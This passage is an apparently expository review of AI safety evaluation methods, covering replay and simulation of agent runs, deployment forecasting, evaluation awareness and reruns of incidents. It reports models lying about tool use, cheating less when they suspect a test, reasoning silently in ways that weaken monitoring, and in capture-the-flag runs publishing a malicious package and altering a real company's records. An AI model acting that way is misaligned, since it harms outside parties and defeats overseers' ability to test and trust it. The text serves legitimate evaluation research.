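- π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model writes aₜ after reading hₜ.
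- E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the environment then responds with oₜ.

The overall failure rate is the sum of P(τ | x) over all trajectories that contain the failure.

In the invented office assistant example, the ambiguous email led the assistant to pick the wrong mailing list in 2% of runs when it could use the address book. Suppose it searches for "team" in 10% of runs, sees both lists, and picks the wrong one 20% of the time. In the other 90%, it searches for "sales team", sees only the right list, and makes no mistake. The overall failure rate is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

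Suppose a tester records the search result from one run and gives it to the assistant in every later run. If the recorded search was for "team", the assistant always sees both lists. If it still picks the wrong one 20% of the time, the measured rate is ten times too high, and in 90% of runs the recorded result is for a search that the assistant never made. If the recorded search was for "sales team", the measured rate is zero.

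The tester therefore has to specify a rule, E, for responding to whatever the model does, rather than a fixed text. E might be a working address book, a recording, a tool simulator, or an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. It also includes the starting state, such as the contents of the mailbox, which the tester has to restore before each run.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same point about tests that use a fixed set of responses. It calls the risk on those responses "off-policy" and the risk on the model's own responses "on-policy". The two risks can differ whenever the fixed responses are distributed differently from the model's own.

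### Rare prefixes with high failure rates

The tester can also split the overall failure rate by prefix:

P(F) = Σ P(reach h) × P(F | h)

Here P(reach h) is the probability that a run reaches prefix h, and P(F | h) is the failure rate from there. The sum must count each run once, for example by using only prefixes that end after the fifth tool call and treating shorter runs as separate cases.

Suppose 1 run in 200 reaches a certain prefix, and 80% of the runs that reach it fail. These runs add 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.4% to the overall failure rate. If the remaining runs fail 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is about 0.5%, and about four fifths of all failures occur in runs that reach this prefix.

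Complete runs are an inefficient way to find such a failure. A tester needs about 750 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it once, whereas two runs started from the prefix have a 96% chance of showing it. But runs from the prefix don't measure how often the model reaches it. If a new version of the model reaches the prefix in 1 run in 20 and fails 40% of the time from there, a test from the saved prefix will show that the failure rate has halved, even though the share of complete runs that reach the prefix and then fail has risen from 0.4% to 2%.

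Failure rates can differ greatly between conversations that end with the same message. *DailySafe* (2026) changed one earlier user message in each of 60 conversations and left the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies unchanged. For example, a garage entrance was 2.10 metres high, and the user's vehicle was either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, supported the user's plan in 3% to 17% of trials when it was risky and in 71% to 85% when it was not. The models were mostly right to change their answers, but a tester who saved only the final request couldn't tell which answers were failures.

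### Leaving the recorded path

A recording matches a new run only as long as the model makes the same choices as before. If a run has a 2% chance of leaving the recorded path at each step, about half of runs will still be on it after 35 steps, and 13% (0.98^100) after 100 steps.

| Chance of leaving at each step | Still on the path after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
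| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The result depends on what counts as leaving the recorded path. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same coding agent usually diverge within the first few percent of tokens, so almost no run stays on the path if every word has to match. A more useful rule is that a run leaves the path when the real environment would have responded differently from the recording, so a reworded search that returns the same result doesn't count as leaving.

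With this rule, the recorded and live tests are identical until a run leaves the recorded path, so their failure rates can't differ by more than the share of runs that leave. If a run has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, the largest possible difference after 100 steps is about 10 percentage points. At 2% per step, it is 87 points, which is too large a bound to be useful.

Discarding the runs that leave the path doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining runs are not a random sample. If careful runs tend to leave it by making an extra check, the runs that stay will fail more often than average.

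A scripted user causes similar difficulties. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes an earlier simulator that played a coding agent's user with scripted messages. When the agent departed from the recorded session, none of the scripted messages fitted, so the simulator mostly accepted the agent's work or told it to continue, even though a real user might have objected.

### Compounding errors

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, formalised this problem. The usual method trained the program on situations the expert had encountered. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the program's own actions influence the situations it encounters later. They showed that its errors can compound, and that the bound on them grows with the square of the task's length.

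Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the program's expected total cost over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the program's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. The T² arises because the program has a chance ε of making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and that mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went. It may then get all the remaining steps wrong, at a cost of up to T.

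With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, a test on the expert's data would suggest 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound allows 10. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number is:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For the same values, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes. It describes a case where one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

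The guarantee is better when the tester measures ε in the situations that the program itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, such as sending a confidential file, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

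Ross and colleagues used this idea in a training method called DAgger. In each round, the program acts, the expert says what to do in the situations that result, and those answers are added to the training data. One of their tests was steering a car in a racing game.

Developers of self-driving cars distinguish two kinds of test for the same reason. In an open-loop test, the program receives recorded footage and the tester compares its steering with the human driver's. The program's steering doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the program's steering. A program that always steers slightly too far left may do well in the open-loop test, because every image shows the car where the human driver kept it, in the middle of the lane. In the closed-loop test it may drift off the road. A test that gives an agent recorded tool results is also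 open-loop.

The bounds describe the worst case, so they don't show that language models actually get worse in this way. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, compared one-step accuracy with the accuracy of whole simulations. The data included 9,455 published runs in which groups of 32 LLM agents revised their opinions over eight rounds. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion, then used those models to generate all the later rounds from their own outputs.

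Giving these models the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved one-step predictions in all 16 settings and usually improved forecasts of the group's average opinion. Adding past opinions improved one-step predictions in 15 settings but made no clear difference to the group forecasts. In one setting, adding the neighbours' opinions reduced the one-step error score from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the error in the group's average from 0.421 to 0.531, on a scale where opinions run from −1 to 1. Itkin singled out this setting because the two measures moved in opposite directions, so it shows only that this can happen. The study tested imitations of language models and did not measure the safety of the language models themselves.

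### The same information over several turns

The best-known evidence on language models comes from ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding and arithmetic into small pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation so far. Across 15 models and six types of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

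These are the average scores of two models on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Splitting the instruction did little harm when the model received all the pieces together. In the last row, the final message also contained all the pieces, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received them in a single message. The earlier conversation must account for the difference. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then relied on their wrong answers.

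Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced this gap for GPT-4o from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the whole instruction at once, but a gap of about 30 points remained when it came over several turns. A tester therefore needs more runs to estimate a failure rate for a conversation than for a single message.

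Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). They then replayed the recorded user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 because the effect varied by task. Scores rose by 0.223 for writing tool calls but fell by 0.133 for coding, perhaps because writing code requires access to earlier drafts.

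When the model's earlier replies were replaced, about 51% of the failed conversations succeeded and 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these reversals would also occur in reruns with nothing changed. To measure the effect of chance, the team regenerated the final answers in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B. Scores were 0.36 higher with the replaced replies than with the original ones, so the model's earlier replies contributed to those failures. But the user's messages stayed as recorded, whereas a real user would have responded to the changed replies.

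*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes one way a model's own replies can cause errors. The model's summary of an earlier turn may preserve an outdated detail, such as a room assignment the user has since changed, which then competes with the correct one. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the performance drop in multi-turn conversations to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model understands, rather than simply to unreliable models. Under either explanation, a one-message test does not reliably predict how a model will perform in a conversation.

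Safety may fall in a similar way. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that models safety-trained on single-turn data lost over 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests. Safety improved in both single-turn and multi-turn tests when training used multi-turn conversations in which the other side reacted to the model.

### Harm that appears only in a sequence

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) has 483 test cases built from sequences of two to six tool calls. Each call seems reasonable by itself, but the last one does harm because of what the earlier calls changed. For example, deleting a file is harmless if another copy exists, but an earlier call may have deleted that copy. A test that presents each call separately would miss the failure.

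The team tested agents based on eight models, and most carried out the harmful final call in over 90% of cases. Prompting GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits before each call lowered its failure rate by up to 28.8%, but the rate stayed at or above 58.6%.

These figures are failure rates from a prepared prefix. A program wrote the earlier messages and tool calls in advance, and the tested agent took over only for the final stage, where the simulated attacker could send up to three messages and adapt them to the agent's replies. To get the overall failure rate, a tester would also have to measure how often the agent makes the earlier calls itself. It probably would make them in many cases, because they look harmless. But an agent that asked a question or chose another tool could miss the prepared sequence.

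### Comparisons of fixed and live tests

Several 2026 studies tested models on the same cases with both fixed inputs and inputs that depended on the model's replies. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with a simulated user that reacted to the model and 35.0% with recorded user messages. By these averages, recorded messages seem almost as good a test as the simulated user.

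The team chose pairs in which one model had passed a case and the other had failed it, then gave one model the user messages recorded with the other. The individual results were much less similar when the recording came from another model.

| Recorded material | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changes when the recording came from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
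| Full conversation before the final answer | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

A recording can therefore pass on some of the strengths and weaknesses of the model that produced it. The rates come from cases where the two models had disagreed, so they would probably be lower in a random sample. The changes also went in both directions, so they could largely cancel out in an average.

The strongest comparison on safety comes from *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, in which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five phone-operating agents 50 harmful tasks each, both on real phones and on recorded screens. On the real phones, a person checked each action first and blocked any that would have done real harm. With the recordings, the agent saw the next screen if its action matched the recorded one, and the test stopped at the first mismatch.

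In 89.6% of the 250 cases, the two tests agreed on whether the agent refused. But two of the agents never refused, so the tests were certain to agree in their 100 cases. For the other three agents, the tests disagreed in 26 of 150 cases, or 17%.

The recordings were much less accurate about whether the agent completed the task. The agents completed 172 of the 250 tasks on the phones, but the recorded test marked 113 of these as incomplete, though not as refusals. Sun and colleagues attribute this to agents reaching the same goal by a different route. They treat the recorded success rate as a lower bound on the real rate, which it was for all five agents. A tester who took it as an estimate of that rate would have missed about two thirds of the harmful completions.

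Some tests are called live even though only part of the input depends on the model's earlier outputs. In *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), five models had to spot scams in conversations about renting a home, reading each conversation either one message at a time or all at once. Reading one message at a time raised the share of scams in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the problem from 63.3% to 81.3%, but lowered GPT-4o's share from 49.6% to 34.2%. The scammer's messages never changed in response to the model, so only the model's own earlier answers depended on its behaviour. Models also had several chances to answer when they read one message at a time, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

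A live test doesn't always give a different result from a scripted one. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared scripted and live conversations between people who speak different languages, with a model as interpreter. The scores differed significantly in only 4 of 12 comparisons, all in favour of the live version. An interpreter passes on what others say, so a good translation may leave the next speaker with much the same message to answer. An agent that chooses its own searches and actions has far more influence on what it reads next.

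## How well do recorded conversations and simulated tools reproduce failures?

A recording of a failed run contains the model's outputs and the environment's responses. To rerun the case, a tester can replay the whole recording, regenerate some parts, or keep only the opening and regenerate the rest.

| Method | Taken from the recording | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Every model output and tool result | What happened, and whether new code between the calls changes it | Whether the model would do the same again |
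| Partial replay | Chosen outputs and results | Whether a changed part, such as a stricter tool, stops this failure | How often other runs reach the same situation |
| Regeneration from a prefix | Only the opening | How often the failure occurs from that point | Failures that need a different opening |

Suppose the office assistant has sent the sales figures to the wrong list. In a full replay it makes the same mistake every time, so 100 replays count as one observation. If the tester keeps the assistant's choice of list but runs a new version of the mail tool, the replay shows whether that tool would have blocked the message. Only regeneration shows how often the assistant picks the wrong list.

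### Replaying part of a run

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe software for the first two methods. A developer marks each point where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle stores the input and output at each one. In what they call cut-point replay, the developer chooses which points run again with new code, and Chronicle supplies the stored outputs for the rest.

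Chawla and Koul's benchmark has six recorded failures. In one, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. For each failure, they wrote a guard, such as a cap on the size of an order. The cut-point test kept the recorded order and ran the tool again. In all six cases, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the guarded one. When they also took the tool's result from the recording, the test failed with every version, because the recorded result was unsafe whatever the new code did.

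They then made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and no undetected change let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 made no relevant difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could detect them. Suppose an edit raises a cap from $10,000 to $100,000. Both caps block the recorded order of $190,000, but only the old one would block an order of $50,000. A partial replay tests a repair against one input, but added material could lead the agent to place a different order.

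Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions. However, all six agents used a program with fixed replies instead of a language model, so the repetitions show that the replay software works but don't show that a real model would repeat the failure.

A replay can also stop matching its recording. Chronicle raises an error if the new run reaches a replayed point more or fewer times than the original did, but it doesn't detect when the same points occur in a different order.

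### Deployment simulation

A developer about to release a model has no recordings of its failures, but does have conversations between users and the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them. The method, which the company announced in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
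2. Have the new model write the next response. Generating a new output from a saved prefix in this way is called resampling.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of failure.
4. Use judge models to count each known kind of failure. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judges to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed their data to be used to improve OpenAI's models. They excluded conversations that had attached files or came from business accounts, the coding tool Codex, or software that calls the models directly. The judges looked for 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to false statements about what a tool had returned.

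Here the developer starts with real contexts and counts the failures, whereas red-teamers usually find a trigger first and then add context. Nobody selects the inputs for having caused a failure, so the winner's curse does not inflate the rates. But the result is an average over ordinary use, and the developer can estimate the rate for a particular trigger only if it appears often enough in the sample.

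### Forecasts and real rates

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the method could predict which failures would become more or less common. They compared it with an older OpenAI test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six changes the difficult prompts missed involved extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

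A developer can't know in advance which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 comparisons, large and small, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the real rates, both methods were right in 7 of 9.

Predicting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But many rates hardly change between releases, so a developer could also do well by assuming that each rate will stay the same. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation is better).

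The simulation did better than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, this comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all of them.

The table shows five of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
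|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common, which the previous-rate baseline missed. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected a fall, but the behaviour became three times as common.

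This error is too large to be due to chance. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means three or four cases in 200,000 conversations, but at the real rate there would have been about 70.

The team registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The March forecasts did not beat the previous-rate baseline either (p = 0.64).

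### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the prefixes differ from those the new model will receive, or because the rerun environment differs from the real service. To separate these two causes of error, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own users.

Let r(X → Y) be the failure rate when model X continues conversations recorded with model Y, and let r(X) be X's real rate. Then:

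r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first bracket measures the error from off-policy prefixes, because only the prefixes change between its two terms. In the second bracket, the model and the source of the prefixes stay the same, so any difference comes from the environment.

Suppose the new model's real failure rate is 20 per 100,000. The simulation gives 10 per 100,000 with the new model's own prefixes and 15 with the old model's. The simulated environment halves the rate and the old prefixes raise it by half, so the forecast is 0.75 times the real rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, the forecast makes the simulation look more accurate than it is.

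In the real data, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating responses differed from the software serving real users, a problem they have since fixed.

Off-policy prefixes therefore mattered less than the theory of compounding errors might suggest. This may be because the new model wrote only one response per conversation, so it could not drift further and further from the recording. The old and new models were also neighbouring versions of GPT-5, whose users may have had similar conversations.

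The average rates may also hide larger changes in individual cases, as they did in the TurnFlow tests.

The date of the prefixes may also matter. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. This suggests using the newest conversations available, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

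### Later turns and rare failures

The simulation stops after one response, which can include tool calls, so the method misses failures that develop over several further exchanges. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments.

The method also can't find a failure that never occurs in the sample. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI puts the detection limit for its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A severe failure rarer than that would still affect many people if the model had hundreds of millions of users.

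Williams and colleagues suggest drawing more of the sample from risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. For example, a developer could include risky conversations at 100 times their normal frequency and count each failure in them as one hundredth of a failure. This would not help with failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because no old conversation contains it.

The automated search for new kinds of failure has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's later simulation of that release showed that the search would have found it. This is limited evidence, because the behaviour was fairly common and the test was retrospective.

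### Public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't see a developer's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final response to about 100,000 of these conversations.

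Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 across three versions of GPT-5, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. With GPT-5.1, the WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking at close to the real rate, although they predate that behaviour by more than a year.

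This supports the idea that many failures do not need a closely matched context, though others do. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll thought were most connected to work with tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Because the figure averages raw ratios, a few extreme errors may account for much of it. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

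Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When the judge could not see this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling, because the reasoning may be the only place the model expresses doubt.

Public conversations can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test of invented high-stakes situations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because Petri mostly measures ordinary failures or because ordinary failures predict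 serious ones.

### Simulated tools

An agent's next response can depend on hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites those calls used may have changed since the recording. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could also leak data or delete files during the test. A tool simulator avoids these risks by having a second language model write what each tool would have returned.

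Unlike the recorded phone screens in Sun and colleagues' test, the simulator can answer calls that are not in the recording. But an invented answer may be wrong. If the office assistant searches for "team" and the simulator returns one mailing list instead of two, the failure doesn't occur because the result is no longer ambiguous.

Williams and colleagues tested a simulator on about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees working with Codex. They gave it four aids:

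- **The original run.** The simulator can repeat the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one. It can also reproduce temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. This aid is less useful when the new model takes a very different path.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the files in an isolated environment and return the real output.
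- **A database of earlier tool calls and their results.** These come from other conversations and show what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up information without changing anything.

To test realism, GPT-5.4 was shown two continuations of the same conversation, one real and one with simulated tools, and asked to pick the real one. When the simulation used none of the four aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits seemed to add up.

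This shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart, but another model might. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tool results, and it may miss flaws in its own writing. Realistic output can also be incorrect. For example, a mailing list with an invented member can look real.

A second test compared failure rates directly. When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded work with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This result is more useful to testers because the test measured failures rather than how the tool output looked.

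### Additions that reveal the test

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it thinks it is in a test. Let A mean that the model treats the situation as a test. The failure rate with an addition c is then:

P(F | x + c) = P(A) × P(F | A) + P(not A) × P(F | not A)

Suppose the office assistant picks the wrong list in 40% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 5% when it does. A tester adds a simulated address book full of names like "Test User 1", and the assistant now suspects a test in 80% of runs. The failure rate falls to 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%, a persistence ratio of 0.3. A real address book with the same lists might have left the rate at 40%, so the drop could be mistaken for masking. The tester can check by replacing the artificial names with realistic ones.

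One experiment with a recent model found an effect of about this size. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher peralice used a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one line at the start to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, a persistence ratio of 0.21. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

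Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling them they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions, and the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. The line in peralice's experiment may have had an effect because it mentioned agent behaviour, and so also partly described the test's purpose.

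A model may also take more risks if it thinks its environment isn't real. In the incidents that Anthropic later reran, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

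### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation came from a test, and they checked the original model's reasoning both for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about oversight.

| Measure | Real traffic | Deployment simulation | Traditional alignment tests |
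|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | Almost 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning mentions oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% to 76% |

Traditional ability tests were just as recognisable, at 98.9% to 100%. The model usually relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for homework help.

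Real and simulated traffic are unsurprisingly similar, because both consist of real conversations with a new response at the end. This similarity doesn't show that a simulation with invented tool results, documents or users would be as hard to recognise.

The three measures can also give different results. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified every run of SWE-Bench, a standard set of programming problems, as a test. During those runs, it mentioned oversight in its reasoning 29% of the time and never stated that it was in an alignment test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the think tank IAPS cites a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A tester who discards only the runs in which the model mentions a test will therefore keep many in which it could have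 recognised one.

In some tests, more recent models mention far more often that they might be being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

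The institute also found that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A model may therefore recognise a test without showing any sign of it in its text. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

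None of these rates shows how much the awareness changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong author cheema, makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, the report gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much.

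## What did reruns of real incidents show?

A real incident leaves testers with a record of a model doing harm outside a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents and reran parts of three of them with edited evidence. Hints that the targets were real often made little difference, while blunt statements and direct instructions usually stopped the harm. The one good decision in the recordings rarely recurred in the reruns.

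### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions didn't state which systems were in scope. They told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
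|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them. | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, then downloaded and altered its user records | The company's system stopped responding |
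| An internal research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut it down, then broke into a neighbouring company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried to abort but couldn't, then broke into an outside system | The model used up its tokens |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found the first three incidents. These involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Rerunning an incident estimates only the failure rate from a given prefix, P(F | h), not this overall rate.

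### How the reruns worked

For the three incidents it studied in depth, Anthropic used the following procedure:

1. Cut the transcript at a chosen point, such as just before a harmful action.
2. Edit what the model sees, for example by changing a tool result, inserting a user message or writing the opening words of the model's reasoning.
3. Let the model continue for one or more turns. In the longer reruns, another Claude model acts as the tool simulator.
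4. Have a judge model check whether the harmful action still occurs, and compare the rate with reruns of the unedited transcript.

The reruns give a persistence ratio for each edit, with the recorded prefix as the original input. But the prefix may already contain harmful steps, so part of the failure rate may come from the model continuing what it had started. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between edits than in the absolute rates, because the judge's errors are more likely to cancel out in a comparison.

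### Evidence that the target was real

Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet it had reached as simulated. If that was why it attacked, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, the researchers added details that made the environment look more real or more artificial, such as genuine or fake security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns.

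At action 67, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns with realistic details, up from about 11% without them. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. At action 58, it took such actions in 74% to 89% of reruns, depending on the condition, and the differences were not significant. A moderate effect is still possible there, because reliably detecting a fall from 89% to 74% requires about 100 reruns per condition.

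The model could also mention that a target might be real without acknowledging any danger. When the researchers asked at the end of the reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this possibility 10% of the time without added evidence, 17% with realistic details and 3% with artificial ones. These figures combine both points in the transcript, and the margins of error for the 10% and 17% figures overlap.

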